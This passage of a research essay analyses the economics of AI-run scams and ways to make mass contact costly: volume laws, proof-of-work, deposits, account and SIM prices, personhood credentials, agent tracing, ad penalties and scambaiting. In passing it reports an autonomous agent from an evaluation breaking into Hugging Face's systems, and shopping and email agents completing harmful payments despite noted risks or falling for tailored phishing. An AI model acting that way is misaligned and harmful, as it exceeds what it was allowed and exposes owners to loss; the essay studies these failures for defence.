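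| Delivery-fee scam | $3.00 | $0.01 | 300-fold | 7-fold |
| Four-day romance, ordinary compound worker | $4.40 | $0.20 | 22-fold | 7-fold |
| Four-day romance, worker with AI tools | $1.07 | $0.20 | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| Month-long romance | $33.00 | $0.54 | 61-fold | 7-fold |
| Political chat, staff at $5 | $5.00 | $0.05 | 100-fold | 2-fold |

The cost of conversation alone falls more than tenfold in four of the five rows, but total cost, in the last column, does so in none. Total cost is closer to Bankston and Soltani's method, because they counted every marginal cost of an investigation. By that standard, AI has made persuasion much cheaper, but not yet "radically" cheaper in their sense.

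The figures of seven depend on invented account costs, however. If accounts for the delivery-fee scam cost 32 cents per conversation instead of 50, the total would fall more than tenfold. Under the rule, a platform that then made fake accounts more expensive would, oddly, bring the scam back below the threshold, even though the AI agent would be just as cheap and persuasive as before.

The third row again raises the question of which baseline to use. A fully automated scam replaces workers with AI tools, just as GPS replaced beepers, so those workers are the previous generation. If an industry automates in several steps, each step can cut costs fivefold and stay under the limit, even though two such steps together make the work 25 times cheaper.

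### Doing a lawful thing efficiently

A simple objection to all such rules is that anyone allowed to do something slowly should also be allowed to do it quickly. A defence of licence-plate cameras on the website of the political writer Richard Hanania applies this to the police. It argues that an officer can stand on a street and write down number plates, so a camera that does the same is only more efficient, and anyone who objects has to explain the "limiting principle". The Court wrote in *Knotts* that it had never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality.

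Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome more efficient police work, but not a sudden, radical increase in police power without new safeguards. Surden's point about unnoticed barriers supports them. The people who let officers watch the street were not deciding whether the government could record every car in the country, because that was impossible at the time.

The objection is harder to answer for private persuaders, because the First Amendment protects their right to speak to strangers, whereas the police follow cars under a power that the public lends them and can restrict. A pamphleteer who buys a faster printing press doesn't lose the right to speak. But US law has restricted recorded calls more than live ones since 1991, which shows that this right doesn't always include a right to use the cheapest method. Recorded calls interrupt people who haven't agreed to receive them, though,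 so the law better supports limits on unsolicited contact than limits on talking to people who want to listen.

### Where the line falls

*The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) urges courts to reject the mosaic approach because it is too hard to apply. A judge would have to decide how much surveillance is too much and which acts to add together. With persuasive agents, a court would similarly have to decide whether to count messages, conversations, people or hours, and whether to combine the work of ten agents that share an owner.

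The tenfold rule partly answered this complaint, but someone must still choose the baseline and the costs. Legislatures can set numerical limits more easily than courts can, because a judge who draws a line at seven days has to find a reason for it in the Constitution. A legislature can set a limit of 2,500 emails a day much as it sets a speed limit, and change it later.

Timing such rules is also difficult. Kerr advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because early rules are likely to be wrong. But a technology can also change while courts wait. The *Chatrie* ruling came seven years after the 2019 robbery, and by then Google had moved the data onto users' own devices and could no longer answer such requests. The price of AI conversation may change even faster, so a law based on a cost ratio measured in 2025 could soon be out of date. A rule against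 posing as a human would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on the price.

### Why the question matters most for lawful persuasion

Fraud is illegal at any scale. A scammer who obtains one $70 delivery fee by lying has already committed a crime, so a new limit on the number of conversations would add little except perhaps another charge or a longer sentence. Scale matters more for acts that are lawful one at a time, such as political argument, fundraising and honest but persistent selling. In the United States, the First Amendment also protects these acts most securely, especially political speech.

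Jeremy Jaynes was sentenced to nine years in prison for sending more than 10,000 emails with false routing information on each of three days. In *Jaynes v. Commonwealth* (2008), Virginia's Supreme Court overturned his convictions and struck down the law, even though his own emails were commercial spam. The law covered all unsolicited bulk email, whatever it said, and hiding the routing information was the only way to send email anonymously. The law could therefore have punished someone for anonymously emailing the Federalist Papers, essays supporting the US Constitution that were originally published under a pseudonym.

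The court struck down Virginia's law despite its high threshold, because a political writer can also want to reach 10,000 people in a day. Virginia later limited the law to commercial email, as Congress had done with the federal law from the start. A similar limit on AI agents could cover sales conversations but would leave out most of the political persuasion for which scale matters.

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) concerned noncommercial bulk email. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over nearly two years. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property. California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel, four to three, because the emails had not damaged its computers or slowed them down. Earlier courts had accepted the claim against spammers who sent enough email to burden an internet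 provider's computers.

If each email took ten seconds to read and an employee's time was worth $15 an hour, Intel's employees would have lost up to $8,750 worth of time, but the majority held that distracting employees did not injure the computers. That reasoning would protect most persuasive agents, since text conversations put very little load on the recipient's machine. A legislature could still pass a law that treats lost time as a harm, as Congress did for phone calls.

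Hamidi also wrote openly about his own dispute with Intel and offered to stop writing to anyone who asked. An AI system that argues for a candidate, identifies itself and stops on request would be in a similar position. A system that poses as 50 invented neighbours would be harder to defend. The court in *Jaynes* protected anonymous speakers but did not consider a speaker who poses as many people.

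## Making senders pay for contact

Legal limits on message volume deter only senders who can be found and punished. A charge for contacting strangers also affects criminals abroad, if nobody can deliver a message without paying it. A charge on each message raises *c1*. A higher price for accounts, phone numbers or identity checks raises *a*, and also raises *c1* if the attacker uses up accounts on messages that nobody answers.

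An attacker can pay at most r(qV − c2 − a) for a first message. Storm's figure in the table comes from its measured sales. The other rows combine the earlier cost estimates for AI-run scams with invented reply and payment rates.

| Scheme | r | q | V | Most the attacker can pay per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy emails | – | – | – | 0.0008 cents |
| Delivery-fee scam | 2% | 2% | $70 | 1.8 cents |
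| Month-long romance | 1% | 1% | $2,000 | 14.5 cents |
| Month-long investment scam | 1% | 0.5% | $10,000 | 44.5 cents |

A one-cent charge per contact is more than 1,000 times what each pharmacy email earned. The romance scam takes in 20 cents per contact and keeps 14.5 cents after paying for conversations and accounts, so the charge would remove about 7% of its profit. Such a charge would have ended the old kind of spam, but it would hardly affect a persuasive agent that takes thousands of dollars from each victim.

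Honest senders would pay far more in total. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) estimated that a one-cent charge per email would cost $91 billion a year, which matches their estimate of 25 billion legitimate emails a day. That is more than four times Rao and Reiley's later estimate of what spam cost its recipients. The comparison exaggerates the charge's harm, because the money goes to whoever collects it, while time spent deleting spam is lost.

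### Paying with computer time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for each email, an idea now called proof of work. They chose a puzzle instead of a fee because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp.

The sender's computer makes a puzzle from the message, the time and the recipient's address, solves it, and attaches the answer to the message. Solving the puzzle might take ten seconds and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. In one such puzzle, the sender's computer finds a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number. With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, this takes at least about 1,000 multiplications. The recipient's computer checks the answer with one multiplication, by squaring it.

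The sender's computer must solve a new puzzle for each recipient, so sending in bulk doesn't reduce the computation per recipient. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a computer can send at most 8,640 emails a day. Friends and other regular correspondents would be on a list that lets their mail through without a puzzle.

The difficulty is choosing a puzzle that stops spammers but spares everyone else. In the corrected version of their paper, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average computer sent 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. They then calculated how much a puzzle would have to limit spammers.

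A spammer who buys computers might spend $1 a day on each and want another $1 in profit. Advertisers once paid 0.1 cents per email and might again, so the spammer would need to send 2,000 emails a day from each machine to bring in $2. To keep the spammer below that volume, the puzzle for each email has to take at least 43 seconds.

Criminals who infect other people's computers pay for neither the machines nor the electricity. If they control a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email means limiting each one to 250 emails a day, so the puzzle required for each email has to take 346 seconds to solve.

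The stricter limit is only about four times what an average computer sends. The looser limit is 33 times the average, but it falls to about eight times because spammers can buy machines that solve puzzles four times as fast. Laurie and Clayton checked these margins against a day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. A limit of eight times the average would have blocked some mail from 0.6% of customers, and a limit of four times would have blocked some from 1.6%. When mail was counted by the hour, those shares rose to 5% and 13%, because many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending email.

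Even the 346-second puzzle would do little to deter a romance scammer. At $1 per machine per day, it costs 0.4 cents per email, about 3% of the scam's profit, while an honest sender waits almost six minutes. Clayton wrote in a 2018 discussion, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, that such puzzles only "freeze out low profit-margin spam".

In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) replied that the puzzle need not be equally hard for everyone. In the simpler of their two schemes, a sender using a new internet address must solve a 350-second puzzle for each of the first 14 emails, which takes 82 minutes in all. If none of those emails looks like spam, the time drops to ten seconds per email. If a filter identifies even one email as spam, the time returns to 350 seconds.

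Liu and Camp answer the objection about honest senders fairly well. They assumed that filters catch 98 to 99% of spam and wrongly flag about 1% of honest email. If an address needs another 14 clean emails after each flag, an honest sender spends about 55 seconds per email on average, while a pharmacy spammer almost never spends less than 350.

But it works only if the filter can detect the attacker's messages, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of their artificial romance dialogues. If the filter flags a scammer's friendly greeting as rarely as anyone else's, both senders spend the same 55 seconds per message, and one machine can contact nearly 1,600 strangers a day.

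People still propose the idea. In August 2025, someone on a network engineers' mailing list suggested that senders put up a stake for each message. *anti-spam WKBIs, Worsening google service reputation and abuse* (Levine, 2025) responded by pointing to Dwork and Naor and calling it a clever idea that "doesn't work in practice".

### Deposits that the recipient can keep

A refundable deposit is meant to solve the same problem by letting recipients decide who pays. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed one called an attention bond in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. The recipient sets the amount, and strangers must deposit it before their message is delivered. After reading the message, the recipient keeps the money or returns it. People who already know each other pay nothing.

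A sender's average cost per message is the deposit times the chance of losing it. If the deposit is 50 cents and recipients keep it from honest strangers 2% of the time, an honest message costs one cent. If they keep it from romance scammers 80% of the time, a scam message costs 40 cents, more than the 14.5 cents at which the scam breaks even. The scam stops being profitable once recipients keep the deposit 29% of the time.

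Scammers know what they are sending before the recipient does, so they can expect to lose a deposit, whereas a flat charge costs every sender the same. BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks* quotes Van Alstyne on plans by Yahoo and AOL to sell bulk senders direct access to inboxes. He expected this to reduce deceptive email but increase advertising, because companies that could afford the fee would look legitimate.

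Recipients may set the deposit too high, however. Suppose sending is otherwise free, the values senders place on their messages are spread evenly from nothing to $1, and reading an average message leaves the recipient 10 cents worse off. In Loder and colleagues' model, if recipients always keep the deposit, the best deposit for everyone together is 10 cents. Senders then pay for the loss they cause, and 90% of the messages still go out. A recipient who wants to make as much money as possible asks for 55 cents, half the sum of the top value and the loss, and only 45% of the messages go out.

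Loder and colleagues also show that a deposit can work better than even a filter that makes no mistakes. Such a filter blocks every message the recipient would rather not read, including some for which the sender would have paid more than the recipient's time was worth. This is a good argument for deposits in advertising but a poor one in fraud, because a scammer could pay 10,000 people 20 cents each for their attention and recover the full amount by stealing $2,000 from one of them.

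The scheme also needs a payment system that criminals can't abuse. A scammer who takes over someone's account could spend the owner's money on deposits, and a dishonest recipient could invite strangers to write and then keep their deposits. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment in which charging made people send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully, but the experiment did not test criminals with stolen accounts.

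### What a fake account costs

A charge hurts attackers more than honest users when attackers need far more of whatever is being charged for. Spammers needed to send only several times as many emails per computer as some ordinary people. Charging for accounts works better than charging for emails because most people verify one phone number and keep it for years, whereas an attacker needs a new number every time a platform closes an account.

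The fake-account prices given earlier for the United States, Britain and Japan come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the index. The table also includes Russia and Australia, using the same University of Cambridge figures, and shows how much each price adds to the cost of a first message.

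| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | If the account lasts for 20 messages | If it lasts for 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.4 cents | 0.04 cents |
| Britain | $0.10 | 0.5 cents | 0.05 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 1.3 cents | 0.13 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 16 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Japan | $4.93 | 25 cents | 2.5 cents |

If platforms closed each account after 20 messages, a romance scammer who can pay 14.5 cents per message would lose money using Australian or Japanese numbers but would hardly notice the cost of British ones. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial", which is true of the first three rows of the table.

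The Cambridge team argues that regulating SIM cards would discourage manipulation. The high verification prices in Japan and Australia are consistent with that, but both countries have expensive SIM cards as well as photo identification rules, so it's unclear how much the rules contribute. COTSI's *Methodology* also weights asking prices by the number of verifications on offer, so the figures don't measure how many people buy at those prices.

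An attacker can often avoid using phone numbers from a country where registering accounts is expensive. Facebook doesn't display phone numbers, so an attacker can use an account registered with a Russian number to approach people in Japan. WhatsApp and Telegram do display them, so strict SIM rules probably protect people better on those apps.

Platforms can make fake accounts more expensive without a new law. When researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts by phone, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. The gap largely reflects the difference between virtual numbers, which many platforms can now recognise, and physical SIM cards. If failed attempts cost money too, a 21% success rate raises the average cost of a successful verification from 26 cents to $1.24.

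### SIM farms and false caller numbers

Vendors get phone numbers on physical SIM cards from SIM farms, which are racks of devices that hold thousands of cards. In October 2025, police from several countries shut down one network and seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 active cards. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* reports that investigators linked the network to more than 3,200 fraud cases in Austria and Latvia. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* puts the number of fake accounts it supported at 49 million.

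If all 49 million accounts came from the seized SIM cards, each card produced about 1,200 accounts. Raising the price of a card by $10 would then add less than one cent to the price of an account. The operators had probably replaced many cards over time, so the true number of accounts per card is lower. But one card can serve hundreds of platforms, and vendors earn back its cost mainly from popular apps, so more expensive cards should raise account prices most on those apps and have little effect on prices elsewhere.

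A ban can cut off the supply of one country's numbers. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, though those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The University of Cambridge describes Britain as the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, in April 2025, but the law had not taken effect as of December that year. Its effect on the 10-cent price of a British verification will be a good test of such bans, because SIM cards in Britain should otherwise cost about the same as before.

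Caller authentication is meant to stop callers from making a false number appear on the victim's phone. Large American phone companies have had to sign calls digitally since 2021, so that the receiving company can check whether the caller is entitled to use the number. A scammer who can no longer display a bank's number for free has to obtain a working number. The signature doesn't show whether the caller is honest, and a call from a SIM farm comes from a genuine number. Authentication therefore raises the scammer's cost per call by roughly the price of a number divided by the number of calls made before someone blocks it.

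### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A phone number is weak evidence of a person, because one person can hold thousands. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks each applicant and gives each person at most one credential. Cryptography then lets the holder use a different pseudonym on each website, so that websites can't link the holder's activity across sites and the issuer can't track where the credential is used.

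The main economic effect is that a person banned from a website can't come back under a new name, so an attacker has to rent or steal someone else's credential. Scam compounds already pay $70 to $100 for an identity. At $100, a credential that lasts for 20 first messages costs $5 per message, which would make every scheme in the first table unprofitable. If it lasts for 1,000 first messages, it costs 10 cents per message, and the romance scam is still profitable.

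Credentials would also favour attackers who control many people. A compound with 300 captive workers has 300 credentials, while two people running AI agents from an apartment have only two and would lose much of the advantage that cheap conversation gives them.

But victims can still trust an account that a hacker has taken over from a real person. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of Reuters articles, describes a hacker who took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. A former army officer who had worked with the recruiter lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues also fell for the scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. A credential checked only at registration would not have helped, because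 the hacker took over an existing account.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

People may also want to use AI agents openly, and then it helps to know who is responsible for the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find this out after something has gone wrong. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in something the agent will read, such as a made-up reference number in a reply to a support message. It then asks the company that hosts the model to search its records for that signal within a short period. A match identifies the customer's account.

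Malicious operators may rewrite incoming text before their model sees it, so Chocron and colleagues use signals carried by the content's meaning, which the agent needs to do its job. One such signal is an unusual combination of topic and tone. They report near-perfect detection with simple signals when operators aren't trying to hide, and reliable tracing when operators try to evade the meaning-based signals.

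The method would suit cases like MJ Rathbun's, where the public learned about the operator only because the operator came forward. It would also have helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when an autonomous agent broke into its systems in 2026. The agent came from an OpenAI evaluation, but the two companies made that connection only after separate investigations.

Tracing makes an attacker lose accounts sooner and adds a risk of prosecution, but it doesn't put a price on messages. It covers open-weight models that a company hosts for its customers, but an attacker can escape both tracing and account bans by switching to a model that runs on their own computer.

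### What honest users give up

Photo identification for SIM cards creates a record linking a phone to a name. Someone hiding from a violent ex-partner, or a civil servant talking to a journalist, has good reason to avoid such a record. Tracing requires companies to keep conversations linked to customers' accounts. Chocron and colleagues would allow only authenticated requests and log them for auditors, but their method assumes that the AI company is honest and that the authority has a legitimate reason, so a government could also use it to find a critic.

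Personhood credentials reduce tracking, but someone must still decide who counts as a person. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. Websites that accept only government credentials would exclude them, along with anyone whose government refuses to issue a credential. Accepting several issuers reduces that danger, but someone who can get credentials from five issuers can open five accounts. Adler and colleagues discuss unequal access and the power of issuers as problems a system would have to solve.

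These burdens fall on people who send very few messages, so a platform might reasonably ask for proof only from accounts that contact many strangers. A limit of 20 new contacts a day without identification would not affect most private users. An attacker trying to reach 10,000 people in a day would need 500 unverified accounts, which cost $50 at British prices and $2,465 at Japanese ones.

### Charging suspected scammers more for advertising

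Many scammers already pay for contact. In late 2024, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year, according to internal documents obtained by Reuters. That works out to 0.13 cents per ad view, over 160 times the sales Storm's pharmacy made per email.

Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. If the only alternative to a ban is doing nothing, that threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest business is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer alone (95 ÷ 5). In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids" for suspected scammers below the threshold, which made them pay more to win its ad auctions.

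In principle, this charge is well targeted because it raises c1 only for suspicious advertisers. A Meta spokesman said that tests showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total advertising revenue, but Meta gave no figures for either.

The penalty should work best against scams with small margins. In the first table's delivery-fee scam, each reply leaves 89 cents to pay for advertising. If ads cost 50 cents per reply, doubling the price makes the scam unprofitable. The Israeli-European call-centre network paid its advertisers about $71 per registration ($1,000 per depositor) and still kept $760 to $830 per registration. It could have paid twice as much and remained very profitable.

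Critics object that Meta keeps the money from the penalty. Lawfare argues that the penalty is as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky advertisements as to keep scammers from placing them. If the price doubles and suspected scammers buy 40% fewer ads, Meta earns 20% more from them. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta safety investigator, told Reuters that regulators would not let banks profit from fraud and should not let technology companies do so, according to CNBCTV18's *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025). The reported fall in revenue suggests that the higher prices did not make up for the lost ad sales, but Meta still kept money from advertisers it thought were probably criminals. Dwork and Naor suggested passing fees for bulk mail on to the recipients, and an attention bond does the same. A penalty paid to victims would deter scammers just as much without rewarding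 the platform.

Meta could instead verify every advertiser's identity before accepting an ad, as regulators want (Carrier Management, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Meta calculated that this would probably reduce scam ads significantly but cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of revenue. Taiwanese officials said that scam ads fell significantly after Taiwan made verification compulsory.

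A Reuters reporter's experiment supports the same conclusion. The reporter bought access to advertising accounts for $30 or less each and ran ads promising a 10% weekly return. More than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw them, and dozens asked for more information. Meta's system blocked the reporter from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification, according to the reporter's account in the Taipei Times (2025).

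Neither source shows how many of the scammers shut out of Taiwan gave up and how many advertised elsewhere. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* notes that Meta extended its checks in India and Thailand during 2025 and said it saw signs of success, but published no figures. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that fraudulent advertisers there already used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them. If such documents pass, an identity check costs a scammer little more than the account does.

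## Wasting the scammer's time

Scambaiters pose as victims to waste a scammer's time or collect information. In *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 volunteers who bait technical support scammers, who claim to be from a company such as Microsoft and ask for remote access to the victim's computer. One volunteer said that a successful call typically lasts two to three hours. A three-hour call costs the gang less than $6 at a compound worker's wage, while the volunteer gives up $45 if their time is valued at $15 an hour.

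Baiters never pay, so each one who replies lowers q, the share of repliers who pay. They are false positives in Herley's sense, and the scammer spends c2 on each, plus any accounts the conversation uses up.

### When half the people who reply are fake

The earlier scam earns $2,000 from each victim and gets a payment from 1 replier in 57, so 1,000 genuine replies bring in about $35,000. If 1,000 baiters also reply, half of all repliers are fake. This example leaves out the remaining costs (a) for now.

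| Cost per conversation (c2) | Profit without baiters | Profit with 1,000 baiters | Baiters needed to wipe out the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15,000 | −$5,000 | 750 |
| $0.20 | $34,800 | $34,600 | 174,000 |

The baiters turn a good profit into a loss for a scammer with human staff, but cost a scammer with AI agents $200. A human worker who can keep two dozen conversations open may also lose a real prospect whenever a baiter fills one of them, while an AI operation can open another conversation.

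A scammer with cheap AI agents would probably become less selective, which makes the scam easier to disrupt. At 20 cents a conversation, the most profitable cut-off on Herley's curve draws replies from 18% of the population, and each reply is worth only about 90 cents. Three or four baiters per genuine replier would eliminate the profit. But in a population of 10 million, this would take more than six million baited conversations, and the scammer could respond by becoming selective again.

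Baiters cost scammers more when accounts are expensive. In the month-long romance scam, each baiter costs even an AI-run operation $5.54, of which $5 is the assumed cost of accounts.

### What AI baiters got from real scammers

Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, evaluated a system that used ChatGPT to write to email scammers for five months. Posing as ten different people, it emailed 2,638 scammers' addresses, and the two sides exchanged 18,797 messages. A person reviewed every message before it went out and, during one 34-day phase, could also edit it.

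In 466 cases (18%), the scammer revealed an account for receiving money, such as a money mule's bank account. Only about half of the scammers replied, partly because many of the addresses no longer worked. The paper reports a 32% success rate among those who replied, but 466 is 36% of the 1,285 scammers it lists as replying.

Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days. Human editing hardly changed the success rate. Disclosures came faster in the phase with editing, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9, but that phase lasted 34 days, which may also have left less time for slow disclosures.

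Conversations with scammers who replied lasted 10.6 days on average, but half ended within 4.4 days. The longest ran for 139 days and contained just 20 messages, so days are a poor measure of wasted effort. The scammers wrote 9,320 messages. If each took two minutes to write, the system used up about 310 hours of their time, worth roughly $550 at a compound worker's wage. If each of the 466 disclosures exposed a different account that cost $200 to replace (an invented price), replacing them all would cost about 170 times as much as the lost hours. The operator shared the details with financial institutions, but the paper doesn't report how many accounts they froze.

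Romance and investment scammers take longer to reveal where they want the money sent. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that created fake social media users and waited for scammers to approach them. Over seven weeks in 2025, it talked to 568 scammer accounts. Conversations that got past the opening exchanges lasted 7.8 days on average. Cryptocurrency addresses came up in only 2.9% of conversations, typically after about 74 messages. Cash App accounts came up in 3.7%.

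Chatterbox's language model cost about $2 a day at its busiest, so it cost no more than about $98 over the seven weeks. The scammers sent 21,096 messages. If each took 30 seconds, they spent 176 hours, worth about $310 at scam-compound wages, or about three times the model's maximum cost. If AI agents had run the scams at 20 cents per conversation, the scammers would have spent only about $114, close to the model's $98. The $98 excludes the phones and human reviewers that Chatterbox also needed.

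### Learning to keep a scammer talking

In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI baiters can learn better tactics from experience. They simulated 300 phone scams, 100 with each of three language models. In each call, the same model played both a scammer who wanted payment card details and a baiter who tried to use up the 50 turns allowed while giving out invented details. At each turn, each side reviewed the results of up to 20 earlier calls, then chose one of ten tactics, such as stalling or answering with a question.

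DeepSeek's baiter did best. Its calls lasted 42 turns on average, compared with 23 in an earlier study that used fixed instructions, and the scammer won 41% of them. GPT-4's calls averaged 35 turns with either method, and Mixtral's baiter lost 88% of its calls. The scammer could "win" by obtaining a full set of card details, but the card wouldn't have worked for a real scammer.

The researchers also compared each baiter's tactics with a Nash equilibrium, a mix of tactics for each side where neither side can do better by changing only its own mix. The baiters came closer to it than an agent choosing at random. This is weak evidence of skill, because the researchers derived the equilibrium from the same calls, and some tactics rarely appeared in them.

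Basta and colleagues estimate that a call would cost 10 to 30 cents with DeepSeek, about as much as an AI-run scam conversation. No human scammers took part, and the game leaves out the scammer's doubts about whether the other person is real, so a tactic that keeps a simulated scammer talking for 42 turns might make a real one hang up.

### When the scammer has doubts

Scammers do check whether they are dealing with a real victim. The volunteers told Alsyefi and colleagues that some call centres ignore numbers from internet phone services popular with baiters, or ask callers for a code that appears only on the centre's fake virus warning. Scammers asked Chatterbox for a selfie in a fifth of conversations.

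Satyam and colleagues built their model around this uncertainty. The scammer holds a belief p, the probability that the other party is a genuine victim. At the start, p is the share of genuine victims among the people contacted. Each reply then gives off a signal: green (like a victim), yellow (unclear) or red (like a baiter). Victims produce these signals 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and baiters 20%, 50% and 30%. The scammer updates p by Bayes' rule:

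**new p = p·P(signal | victim) / [p·P(signal | victim) + (1 − p)·P(signal | baiter)]**

If 30% of contacts are baiters, p starts at 70%. One green signal raises it to 89%, a yellow one lowers it to 54%, and a red one lowers it to 28%.

The conversation goes from building trust to telling a story, asking for money and finally revealing an account. The scammer is more likely to move to the next stage when p is high, and can give up at any point. The baiter can't see p, so it chooses each reply from the stage of the conversation and the scammer's last move. Asking for account details often works at the end, but it also looks suspicious. The researchers adjusted each side's strategy to the other's until neither could gain much by changing, then simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting.

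| Baiters as a share of contacts | Baiters who obtain an account | Accounts obtained per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 20 |
| 10% | 39% | 39 |
| 45% | 18% | 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 28 |

Scamming becomes unprofitable when baiters make up 55 to 60% of contacts. By then, scammers are abandoning so many conversations that the supply of information is already shrinking.

Those percentages don't carry over to real scams. In the model, about half of genuine victims pay, and ten turns with a baiter cost the scammer half as much as a payment brings in. But in the month-long romance scam, an AI-run conversation costs less than 0.3% of what a paying victim brings in, even including the cost of accounts.

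The model is more useful for studying the effects of cheaper conversation. When the researchers cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, the scammer stopped abandoning conversations, and the share of baiters who obtained an account rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. Each conversation earned the scammer 37% more. But the scammer's 50 mule accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758, so total earnings hardly changed. That result depends on the assumption that the scammer can't replace lost accounts.

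Reaching more people helps the scammer far more. When the researchers spread the same number of baiters over eight times as many contacts, the scammer got through 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077 before running out of accounts, and earned about seven times as much in total.

### When baiting still yields information

A scammer who wants a bank transfer has to tell the victim where to send it, even if an AI agent does the talking. A baiter can therefore still get the account details by passing for a real victim until the scammer shares them. This gets harder as scammers learn to recognise baiters. In the model, a modest improvement in detection cuts the success rate of baiters who press for details from 22.9% to 9.7%, about the same as for baiters who never press.

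Satyam and colleagues conclude that baiters gain if both sides improve at the same pace. However, the baiter is always ahead on the path they call "equal pace". For example, the baiter scores 0.75 for imitating victims when the scammer scores 0.5 for detecting baiters. The two scores also measure different things, so equal scores wouldn't mean equal effort.

The information then has to reach someone who can act on it before the scammer moves on. One volunteer phoned a bank with a scammer's account details and was told, "I don't know what to do with this." Others send details straight to people they know in banks' anti-money-laundering departments, and one had recently collected about 73 bank accounts from a single scammer. Scammers' phone numbers often last less than a day, while legal orders to banks can take weeks or months.

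Freezing an account also hurts a scammer less if they can get another within minutes, as an agent in the leaked call-centre files did. Cryptocurrency is even harder to block this way because a scammer can create a free new address for every victim.

When an AI agent runs a scam, baiters can also try to find out who owns the agent. A baiter controls one side of the conversation, which is the kind of access Chocron and colleagues' tracing method requires.

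As conversation gets cheaper for scammers, wasting their time loses nearly all its value. Exposing the bank accounts they use is still worthwhile, as long as banks freeze those accounts quickly and replacing them costs the scammer money.

### Agents that read messages for their owners

Few people will bait a scammer, but many could have an AI agent screen their messages. If an agent processes 3,000 tokens per message at 30 cents per million, reading one costs about a tenth of a cent, while ten seconds of a person's time costs about 4 cents at $15 an hour. Screening could therefore remove much of the harm that mass contact does to people who never fall for the scams.

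Holding back messages also lowers the reply rate, r. If agents hold back 90% of the messages, the most the month-long romance scammer can pay per first message falls from 14.5 cents to 1.45 cents. That is barely more than the 1.3 cents per message that US phone verification adds when an account lasts for 20 messages.

How many scams an agent catches depends partly on what its owner asks it to do. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and asked agents running on six language models to do ordinary errands on them, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, the agents completed the payment or other harmful step in 11 to 35% of cases. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites.

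In 45% of the failures, the agent had noted a specific risk before going ahead. Agents that voiced a concern and then proceeded usually cited the owner's request as their reason. In tests on three of the models, adding a one-sentence warning to the request cut failures by 24 percentage points but also lowered the completion rate for errands on honest sites by 3 points. An agent whose only job is to look for scams may therefore protect its owner better than one trying to finish a purchase.

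Messages, especially early ones in a romance scam, may be harder to judge than these websites, where the researchers made sure a warning sign was visible before the last step. The models also mislabeled about 4% of honest sites as scams. If that rate held for messages, and 1 message in 100 were a scam, an agent would hold back about four honest messages for every scam it caught.

Scammers can also target the agent itself. In lab tests in *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), email agents that caught every old phishing email often missed messages tailored to them. Squire's guarded buyer, also a language model, fell for Kimi's invented phone numbers.

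Personal agents could also reply to suspected scammers instead of hiding their messages. The number of baiters would then grow with the number of messages, so scammers could no longer escape baiters by contacting more people. The month-long romance scam would stop making a profit if the agents of another 2.6% of recipients kept the scammer talking at a cost of $5.54 each. If accounts cost the scammer nothing, the share would have to be 36%.

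Such agents would waste the time of any honest strangers they mistook for scammers. They would also have to hold these conversations without access to their owners' money, because agents sometimes fall for scams themselves.

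## Blocking payments and making banks and platforms liable

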